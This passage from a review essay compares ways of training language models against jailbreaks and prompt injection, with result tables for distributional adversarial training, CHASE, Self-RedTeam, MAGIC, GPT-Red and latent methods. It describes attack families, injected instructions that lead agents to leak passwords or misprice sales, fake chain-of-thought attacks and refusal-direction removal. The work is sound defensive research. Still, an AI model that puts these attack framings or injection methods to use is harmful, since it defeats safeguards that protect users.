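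When $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. If training lowers the average loss on diffusion prompts to $-3$, a refusal is typically about 20 times as likely as the harmful answer, even under attack. The average loss on natural prompts is then at most $-2$, and a refusal is still about 7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon=0.8$, the risks could differ by 8, so the loss on natural prompts could be $+5$, the worst possible value, and there would be no guarantee.

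The argument therefore depends on $\varepsilon$, which Hu and colleagues assume is small but do not estimate. This assumption is open to some doubt because developers usually filter harmful material out of pretraining data, as the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) points out. A diffusion model that has seen little of some kind of harm may write unreliable prompts for it.

The training also differs from what the theorem assumes. The theorem averages over all harmful answers in natural text, but training used answers to about 100 requests. It also assumes unfiltered prompts from the diffusion model, whereas Hu and colleagues kept only 16 out of every 1,000. The bound gives a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

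### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested on 100 harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark. Two of the five attacks make 1,000 attempts at each request. One repeats the request unchanged, and the other scrambles the words, capitals and characters in each copy. The fifth attack, inpainting, uses prompts that a diffusion model has filled in. Each figure in the table is the percentage of the 100 requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

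| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambled repeats | Plain repeats | Inpainting | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B**, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
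| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

(Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's deeper internal states, and circuit breakers retrain the internal representations behind harmful answers.)

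Distributional training did much better than the other methods on the worst-case measure, the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. On Llama, that share was 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen, it was 18%, compared with 75%. The Llama model answered the same share of harmless XSTest prompts as the one trained with continuous training, so its improvement did not come from refusing more than other adversarially trained models do.

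The model in the row for diffusion prompts only is a useful control because it trained on the new prompts without any perturbation of its embeddings. It resisted inpainting best of all the Llama models, but scrambled repeats still worked for 88% of requests. With 1,000 attempts per request, a success chance of about 0.2% per attempt is enough to produce that figure. Continuous training reduced the success rate of scrambled repeats to zero, with or without the new prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that a defence needs both coverage and search, and their evidence for this is good.

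### New requests or a new family?

The comparison depends almost entirely on inpainting, because before distributional training every defence had a worst-case rate equal to its inpainting rate or within two points of it. But inpainting makes its test prompts by the same method that made the prompts for distributional training. It therefore tests distributional training on new requests within an attack family it was trained on, while for most of the defences in the table that family is held out. The fall from 88% to 32% on Llama is therefore evidence of only the weakest form of generalisation.

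Even the test requests may not all be new to the model. Hu and colleagues drew their training requests from HarmBench, and *JailbreakBench* took 27 of its 100 requests from HarmBench or from the competition set that HarmBench incorporated.

GCG, PAIR and scrambled repeats are a fairer test of breadth, because distributional training used none of them. Continuous training is the natural comparison, since it lacks only the diffusion prompts. On Llama, PAIR's success rate was 13% after continuous training and 8% after distributional training, while GCG's rose from 4% to 8%. With 100 requests, these differences are too small to mean much. Qwen improved more clearly, from 14% to 0% for PAIR and from 11% to 2% for scrambled repeats. However, distributional training on Qwen also ran 40 attack steps per example, compared with 20 for continuous training, so a better search for attacks may explain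 part of the gain.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, retested the method as a baseline for their own. They used seven attacks and left inpainting out. They report the average StrongREJECT score, here from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Averaged over the seven attacks, distributional training scored 6.3 on Llama-3-8B, against 6.6 for a version of latent adversarial training that always aims at one fixed harmful answer. On Qwen2.5-7B the scores were 8.7 and 10.2, and on Mistral-7B they were 10.9 and 12.7. The lead is consistent but small. (Researchers who run a rival method as a baseline may also tune it less carefully than its inventors would.)

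The results for individual attacks suggest which kinds the training covered poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, distributional training cut the score for translated requests from 15.8 to 6.0. The score for a code-based attack fell only from 23.3 to 19.4, and it was just as hard to reduce on the other two models. A plausible explanation is that LLaDA fills in prompts as people would normally write them, and people seldom wrap a harmful request in program code. If so, even an excellent sample of natural text would miss attacks that rarely occur in such text, and attackers could still use them.

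### An attacker with no templates

Markasserithodi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate their training attacks. The attacking model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4, receives a harmful request and an instruction to rewrite it while preserving its intent. It gets no jailbreak templates or examples to imitate. It writes eight versions of each request and sends them to the target, Llama-3.1-8B. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the eight versions and makes the attacker more likely to produce those with above-average rewards.

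The reward is a product:

$$R=S\times I$$

The bypass score $S$ is the StrongREJECT score of the target's response, and $I$ is a second judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the response fulfils the original request. On 100 pairs of prompts and responses, the second judge's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average of three co-authors' ratings.

Multiplying the bypass and intent scores stops an attacker from getting a high reward by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one, which easily gets a detailed answer. Suppose such a rewrite scores 0.9 for bypass and 0.1 for intent, while an attack that keeps the harmful intent scores 0.6 on both. Averaging the scores would give the rewrite 0.5 and the attack 0.6, which are nearly the same. Multiplying them gives 0.09 and 0.36.

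Trained this way, the attacker came to use fiction, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic settings. Markasserithodi and colleagues call these framings "latent attack primitives", and many named jailbreak methods also use them. The attacker, Hermes 4, did not invent them from nothing, because it had already been trained on a great deal of human text, quite possibly including discussions of jailbreaks. "Template-free" therefore describes only what it was given in this training.

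The defender starts from the same Llama-3.1-8B and is trained in two stages. The first also uses GRPO, on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that had jailbroken the original model. A harmful answer gets a reward of 0, and a refusal gets between 0.55 and 1, depending on how well it explains the reason for refusing and points the user to something safe.

GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, but in this stage every answer to most rewrites complied, so there was nothing to compare. The defender refused only 48% of the rewrites afterward. In the second stage, the researchers sampled many answers from it, using a high temperature to make them more varied, and picked the best refusal for each rewrite. If there was no refusal to pick, another model wrote one. They then fine-tuned the defender on these refusals, along with refusals of plain harmful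 requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones.

### The same pipeline with a different set of attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender against five attack methods not used in its training. These were PAIR, translation into rare languages, TAP (which searches a tree of possible rewrites), AutoDAN (which evolves prompts by mutation), and PAP (which uses persuasion techniques). As a control, they repeated the whole defender pipeline with PAIR prompts in place of their own attacker's rewrites. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, from 0 to 1, on 100 requests from each of two benchmarks.

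| Attack | Benchmark | Original model | Trained on CHASE rewrites | Trained on PAIR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | BeaverTails | 0.629 | 0.451 | 0.080 |
| PAIR | JailbreakBench | 0.705 | 0.565 | 0.195 |
| TAP | BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.310 | 0.522 |
| TAP | JailbreakBench | 0.501 | 0.229 | 0.434 |
| AutoDAN | BeaverTails | 0.618 | 0.304 | 0.539 |
| AutoDAN | JailbreakBench | 0.509 | 0.128 | 0.375 |
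| PAP | BeaverTails | 0.472 | 0.241 | 0.477 |
| PAP | JailbreakBench | 0.646 | 0.298 | 0.593 |
| Translation | BeaverTails | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Translation | JailbreakBench | 0.040 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Mean | | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.342 |

Training on the CHASE rewrites cut the mean score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR prompts cut it by 28.6%. These averages understate the difference because they include PAIR, which only the second defender had trained on. On the four families that neither defender had trained on, the CHASE rewrites cut the mean by about 51% and the PAIR prompts by only about 9%. Nothing else in the pipeline changed, so this is strong evidence that the choice of training attacks can determine whether robustness transfers.

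How far it transfers is less clear. AutoDAN, PAP and TAP search for prompts in different ways, but the researchers themselves say they use the same fictional and persuasive framings that the CHASE attacker found. They are new families if attacks are classified by search method, but largely familiar if attacks are classified by framing. Classifying by framing would also lead us to expect little transfer to translation, which doesn't rely on these framings.

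The score for translated requests hardly changed on BeaverTails. On JailbreakBench it got worse, nearly tripling from 0.040 to 0.115, though it was still low, and the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. The defender trained on PAIR prompts got worse by about the same amount, so the fine-tuning that both defenders shared probably caused the decline.

The defender was also weak against PAIR. On JailbreakBench, it refused PAIR's prompts exactly as often as the original model did, 11% of the time, and the score fell only because its answers were less convincing and specific. PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal, whereas the defender had trained on single finished prompts. The benchmark's ready-made PAIR prompts, which cannot adjust to the defender, never worked. A set of hand-written role-play templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time, which is surprising because the defender's training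 relied so heavily on role-play.

Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the cycle twice, with the attacker and defender each continuing from where they had stopped. The reduction in the mean score grew to 66% after the first repeat and 76% after the second. PAIR's score on JailbreakBench fell to 0.278, but the score for translation on the same benchmark stayed above its original level.

These results all come from one base model with 8 billion parameters. The training and test requests may also overlap slightly, because one appendix lists BeaverTails as the source of the attacker's 1,000 training requests, while another adds JailbreakBench, which supplied half of the test requests. The defender also gave noticeably weaker answers on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

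### Quantity, diversity and realism

"Better coverage" could mean more training attacks, more varied ones or more realistic ones. The two studies suggest that quantity matters least. Hu and colleagues trained Llama models on between 1 and 16 diffusion prompts per request, and as the number rose, the share of requests on which inpainting succeeded fell from 54% to 22%. It was 32% for their main model, which refused somewhat fewer harmless prompts. But each extra prompt was different, so variety increased along with quantity.

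In another run, they kept 16 prompts per request but varied which ones. One model trained on the prompts most likely to draw out the harmful answer, and another on the least likely. When the two models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, inpainting failed on 78% of harmful requests for the first and 39% for the second. Training on a single high-likelihood prompt per request gave 46%, which was still better than training on 16 low-likelihood ones.

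Hu and colleagues' filter measured how well a prompt worked on the target model, not how natural it was, so this result doesn't establish their interpretation that natural prompts teach more than unnatural ones. The 16 worst of 1,000 candidates failed even against the undefended model, and some were probably garbled, so there was little to learn from them. The experiment shows that training attacks should be ones that work. Testing whether they should also read like ordinary text would require prompts that are effective but unnatural.

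The PAIR control in *CHASE* shows that training on effective attacks isn't enough either. PAIR writes fluent prompts and was the strongest of the five attacks on the original model, but training on its output barely helped against other families. The obvious explanation is that PAIR's prompts are too similar to each other, but Markasserithodi and colleagues do not measure how varied the PAIR and CHASE training sets were. The CHASE rewrites may also have differed from PAIR's prompts in other ways, such as how closely they resembled the test attacks.

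Chen and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of variety from the effect of number. Their method trains against vectors added to the model's internal state, selected to push the model towards different kinds of harmful behaviour. Training with the 64 most dissimilar vectors gave the same robustness as training with all 512. They conclude that robustness depends on variety. The result shows that the other 448 vectors were unnecessary, but without a run on 64 similar vectors, it can't show that dissimilarity was the reason.

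Some results count against this view. *AttentionSwitch* rejected slightly more attacks when fitted on a single family of attacks than on its full mixture. It rejected 97.18% when fitted on GCG alone and 98.32% when fitted on human-written jailbreaks alone, with slightly more over-refusal in both cases. Perhaps a method that only rescales attention heads can learn little about the details of any attack.

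*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) covers guard models, which are separate models that flag bad behaviour. Adding more diverse safety data reliably helped them catch scheming, but it made little difference or did harm on other kinds of failure. Variety seems to help when it brings in attacks that the model fails on and that have something in common with future attacks, but adding more kinds of data doesn't guarantee either.

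## The view that a learning attacker supplies the breadth

Hu and colleagues and the developers of CHASE made their training attacks more varied, but a model can overfit to any fixed set of attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) say in *GPT-Red* that adversarial training usually leads to such overfitting because datasets of attacks are limited in size.

The proposed remedy is self-play, which trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other at the same time. Once the defender resists one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. This produces broad robustness only if the attacker keeps finding new kinds of attack, instead of settling on one or returning to old ones, and the defender's resistance carries over to attacks the attacker never produced.

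### One round of self-play

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plainly worded request, either harmful or harmless. As the attacker, the model reasons in private and then rewrites the request. It should make a harmful request stealthier, and make a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for. As the defender, the model sees the rewritten request, but not the attacker's reasoning, and responds.

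A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The defender gains reward for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses it for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's. If each part is worth one point, the totals are:

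| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refused everything would average one point, half of what a perfect defender would get.

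The attacker loses further reward if WildGuard's label for its prompt differs from the label of the original request. This stops it from turning harmful requests into harmless ones, or the reverse. But the check compares only the labels, so an attacker that swapped one harmful request for another would pass. After each batch of rounds, reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

### A guarantee that depends on equilibrium

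Liu and colleagues prove that this contest would end in safety if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. Let $r(a,\pi_D)$ be the average reward of a defender with strategy $\pi_D$ when it receives prompt $a$. Harmful responses score below zero, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. If $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's strategy at equilibrium and $v$ is its reward there, then for every prompt $a$

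$$r(a,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;\min_{a'}\,r(a',\pi_D^*)\;=\;v\;\ge\;0$$

The reward $v$ can't be negative, because the defender could always refuse and get zero. The attacker is already using the prompts that hurt the defender most, so no other prompt can push the reward below $v$.

Since $r$ is an average, a defender could still give an occasional harmful response to a prompt if its other responses made up for it. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *MAGIC* with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to each prompt separately. Both proofs still assume that the attacker can switch to any prompt and that the judge makes no mistakes. A defender that refused everything would also meet the safety condition, so neither proof shows that the defender is useful.

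### Does an arms race produce generalists?

Real training may never get near an equilibrium. The two sides could cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one and losing to an older one. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited the programs, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that did well.

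They first evolved programs against fixed opponents, with a separate run for each of 294 programs written by people. For 96.3% of these opponents, at least one evolved program won or tied. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. The evolved programs were specialists, which is the Core War version of pattern-specific robustness.

Kumar and colleagues then ran an arms race in which they evolved a new program each round to do well against the winners of earlier rounds. They repeated the race from 96 different starting points and tested the resulting programs against 317 unseen human-written ones. The average share of human-written programs that an evolved program beat or tied rose from round to round. One evolved program beat 80.1% and beat or tied 84.5%, but the researchers chose it as an example of strong performance, so it isn't typical.

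Kumar and colleagues found cycles among the strategies, counting trios in which the first program beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. There were 77% fewer such trios when each new program faced up to ten earlier winners than when it faced only the latest one. Performance on unseen opponents improved in both cases, so the cycles did not prevent progress. Programs from independent runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, but not in their code. This convergence was weak, and at the measured rate it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete.

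To preserve variety, the search also kept the best program of each behavioural type, even if programs of other types were stronger. Without this rule, it found worse programs, especially in later rounds.

Core War is a favourable case because every opponent plays the same game and the program that survives wins. A language model has to keep answering harmless requests while it resists attacks, and an attacker can change the kind of task as well as the strategy.

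### Training both sides or only one

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with the usual method of training the defender by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The attack columns give the share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response. WildJailbreak is a large set of disguised requests, and DAN is a set of "do anything now" jailbreaks that people shared online.

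| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 21.7% | 95.6% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 96.8% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 97.1% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.7% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.3% |

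The last row is the version Liu and colleagues recommend, because self-play on its own made the model's ordinary answers much worse. Adding ordinary conversation restored their quality but lost some of the robustness. On WildJailbreak, the recommended version still does clearly better than its defender-only counterpart, but the training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so that test is fairly similar to the training data. On DAN, which comes from a separate source, the advantage disappears.

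Self-play made the attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues trained attackers both in self-play and against a defender that never changed, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. Against the unchanging defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks, and the attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

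It is less clear that this variety is what protected the defender. The version without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, yet its defender resisted far more WildJailbreak attacks than the one trained on a fixed set. It also did better on DAN, at the cost of slightly more over-refusal. Perhaps it matters more that the attacks keep up with the defender's current weaknesses than that they differ from each other. (On Llama 3.1-8B, leaving out the private reasoning did much more damage, and the model answered only about half of the harmless prompts.)

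Liu and colleagues also tested their defenders against attacks that adapt to the target's responses. On the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out an attack over many turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. None of these attack families was used in training, so the drops for PAIR and AutoDAN are real gains against unfamiliar attacks. However, the defenders are compared only with the original model, so the results can't show whether a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks would have gained as much.

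### Separate attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam uses the same parameters for attack and defense. Wen and colleagues argue that these opposite goals make the updates conflict, so their method, MAGIC, uses two models. They first fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. Then they train the two models in turn with GRPO, the algorithm CHASE also uses, freezing one while they train the other.

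The defender was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tested with requests from HarmBench and five attacks it had not trained on. GPT-4o judged its responses.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
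| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did best in every row, including the one for plain requests, where the success rate fell by nearly half. The rates for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN fell by about the same proportion. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the model refusing these requests more firmly in any form, without getting better at recognizing disguised requests. The rate for GCG fell by about three quarters, which is harder to explain that way. Under X-Teaming, at least one of ten attack strategies still worked for 85.4% of requests, compared with 94.9% for the original model.

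Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. This is the most direct test of whether the attacker has to keep learning:

| Defender's training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
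| Attacker fine-tuned, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without special training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method resisted the fewest attacks of the four trained versions, but it was by far the best at answering harmless prompts that look suspicious, and it had the best overall balance between the two. Training against the learning attacker therefore seems to have made the defender better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while the simpler versions seem to have lowered their attack success rates partly by refusing more. Wen and colleagues did not compare versions that answer harmless prompts at the same rate, which would be needed to measure the benefit properly.

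The attacker did find combinations that were not in its examples, such as a role-play prompt translated into French. Role-play and translation are both familiar techniques, but the earlier results on GPT-4 showed that combining techniques matters in itself.

### When the attacker settles on one trick

Training rewards an attacker for success but not directly for originality. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers with GRPO and found that nearly all of the attackers' prompts ended up as requests for help with a thriller or crime novel.

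GRPO reinforces whichever prompts in a group earn above-average rewards. If thriller framings succeed slightly more often than others, the next group will contain more of them. Eventually, every prompt in the group uses a thriller framing. Training can then reinforce the more successful thrillers, but the group has no other kinds of prompt to reinforce.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words less predictable. With the first, a bonus for unpredictability, the attacker also began to mention documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The second remedy changed almost nothing. Both remedies work on individual words, but the collapse is in the overall strategy, so the researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly.

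They ran this comparison with a frozen target, GPT-4.1, which never learned to refuse thriller prompts. Liu and colleagues' collapsed attacker also had a frozen target. The main argument for self-play is that a defender that is also learning should learn to resist an overused framing. Still, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks limited the defenders they trained jointly. Their best defender, based on Qwen2.5-7B, cut the attack success rate from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest, a general set of harmful prompts, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN.

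A stronger attacker seemed to help, but mainly on one benchmark. When an attacker twice the size replaced the 7-billion-parameter one, the defender's failure rate fell from 31.7% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak, but only from 25.7% to 24.0% on DAN. The defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, 88.8% compared with 95.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run. On this evidence, making the attacker stronger does little to protect against attacks it never generates.

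### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran by far the largest test of this view. They trained an attacker called GPT-Red, mainly to find prompt injections. They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. They describe it as the largest documented safety training run.

A round starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as finding a document and summarizing it. The training program chooses a defender model, a goal for the attacker and one place where the attacker may write. The goal might be to make the agent send a password to an outside address, and the place might be a single search result. The attacker, GPT-Red, drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It receives no reward for these practice attempts. When it finishes revising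 or runs out of time, it submits one final attack.

Programs and judge models then check that the attack is valid. It must appear only in the permitted place, and it may also have to fit a length limit or look like genuine output from the tool. An invalid attack gets a reward of zero. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and the defender continues its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was meant to make it do. The defender earns a reward only if it ignores the planted instruction and also finishes the original task.

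Jailbreak rounds work similarly, but a judge scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The program also rejects prompts in which the attacker pastes harmful text and asks for a translation, because the response would look harmful but add nothing new.

In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could test its attacks on the defender, and a model trained through self-play. The defender that trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct prompt injections it had not trained on. This supports the view's central claim, although most of the test attacks came from other attackers OpenAI had trained.

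Self-play alone did not prevent the attacker from collapsing onto a narrow class of strategies, which often happened in preliminary runs with a single defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including several that were each robust to different attacks. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that GPT-Red had found against one often failed against the others, which is consistent with GPT-Red tailoring its attacks to each defender.

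GPT-Red became a very capable attacker. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports a contest in which GPT-Red and human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its flaws, attacked GPT-5.1 on tasks unlike those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%. GPT-Red also took control of a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office and got it to sell expensive items for 50 cents. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

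### What GPT-5.6 can resist

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, on attacks written by GPT-Red, which had stopped learning by then. Earlier production models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the arms race continues, but only from one release to the next.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, which belong at different levels of the ladder of unseen attacks:

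| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half | Strength of the attack | More than 50% resisted |
| One dataset left out of training in each domain | Tasks and scenarios | More than 50% resisted |
| Agentic coding, left out entirely | Domain | More than 50% resisted |
| Fresh attacks by GPT-Red, which could query the model | Attacks adapted to GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
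| Replayed attacks by human red-teamers | Authors of the attacks | 100% resisted |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Individual examples | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The best result in the first three rows was 89%. The coding result is the strongest evidence of breadth, because GPT-5.6 had seen no injections anywhere in that field. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks and had probably used similar strategies in other domains. The worst result was a little above 50%, so nearly half of the attacks in that test may have worked. Wallace and colleagues say that errors in the labels and scoring sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%.

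The fresh attacks come closest to those of an adaptive attacker. GPT-Red could try ideas on GPT-5.6 and revise them, in scenarios unlike those it had trained on. But GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's earlier attacks, and nobody retrained GPT-Red against the finished model. An attacker with different methods might do better.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives more exact figures, from an August update by OpenAI. On Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, 3.77% of indirect injection attempts, which arrive through tools and files, succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of direct attempts, which the user types in. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker making 20 indirect attempts would have about a 54% chance of at least one success. But the successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so many targets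 would be safer than this estimate and some less safe.

The perfect score on human attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because people wrote the attacks for a competition before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adjust them to it. (The automatic grader counted one attack as successful, but the researchers inspected it and judged that to be a mistake.) The test does show that resistance learned from GPT-Red extends beyond the kinds of attacks GPT-Red produces to attacks that people wrote.

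A fake chain-of-thought attack imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so that the model treats the planted text as its own conclusions. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack, and later versions used it often. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% shows that training can fix a serious weakness once an attacker has found it. It is weak evidence about unseen attack families, because this family was almost certainly in the training data. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides GPT-Red.

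### No visible gain on jailbreaks

If self-play had taught GPT-5.6 to resist manipulation in general, we might expect it to resist jailbreaks better too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the score on known prompt injections against search and function-calling tools rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. But on difficult multi-turn jailbreaks from OpenAI's own red-teaming, Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors, including GPT-5.5.

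Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, on multi-turn attacks and on attacks in images. The jailbreak test combines two of these, which is consistent with the lack of improvement on it. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still revising the test. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, handles requests from human red-teamers more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but many things changed between the two models.

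The difference between the two kinds of attack may also matter in itself, because an attacker that mostly plants instructions in search results and files gives the defender much practice at judging whose instructions to follow but little at recognising harmful requests.

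## The view that attacks share an internal weakness

Better coverage and self-play both require a person or program to write the right training attacks. Other researchers have tried to avoid this requirement. They assume that jailbreaks differ in wording but have much the same effect inside the model, either weakening its signal that a request is harmful or stopping that signal from leading to a refusal. If so, developers can disturb the signal directly during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, which should protect it even against attacks that nobody has written yet.

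A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token starts as a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the token's hidden state. Some concepts, including refusal, seem to correspond to directions in the space of hidden states, so that pushing a state along the direction makes the model act as if the concept were more present. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction from a chat model's hidden states is enough to jailbreak it completely.

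### What each method disturbs

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, attacks the model's hidden states rather than its input text. The training program runs a prompt through the first layers, searches for a small change to the hidden states that makes the model misbehave, and updates the model to behave well despite the change. The hope is that hidden states in the middle of the network represent meaning more than spelling, so that one small change can stand in for many rewordings. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, this first version was untargeted, meaning the attack did not aim for a particular harmful output. In some cases it helped a model forget hidden triggers planted by poisoning its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues later developed a targeted version, which pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer during the attack.

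Continuous adversarial training perturbs the input embeddings before they reach the model's first layer. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters this way, without any attacks written as text. The models became substantially more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which were all held-out attack families.

The same researchers developed a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards refusal. With $f_{\theta_0}$ for the original model, the shift is

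$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}-\log\frac{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

and the loss is $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, where $\beta$ is a setting. If $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Training then aims for a model that, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful answer about 7.4 times as strongly as the original did without an attack. Going past the target raises the loss again, so the model has less reason to drift into refusing everything.

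Circuit breakers train the model on harmful answers instead of searching for attacks. The training program records the hidden states these answers produce, then changes the model until the answers' hidden states no longer resemble the recorded ones. A second term in the loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary text from changing. The reasoning is that attack prompts vary endlessly but must all lead to the same kind of harmful answer. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, circuit breakers held up well against GCG and PAIR but much less well against scrambled repeats.

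Refusal-feature adversarial training relies most directly on the premise that attacks share an internal weakness. It estimates the refusal direction from the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. During training, it deletes that direction from the hidden states and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. This takes little compute because one deletion replaces a search for an attack on each prompt. But this training doesn't prepare the model for any jailbreaks that work in another way.

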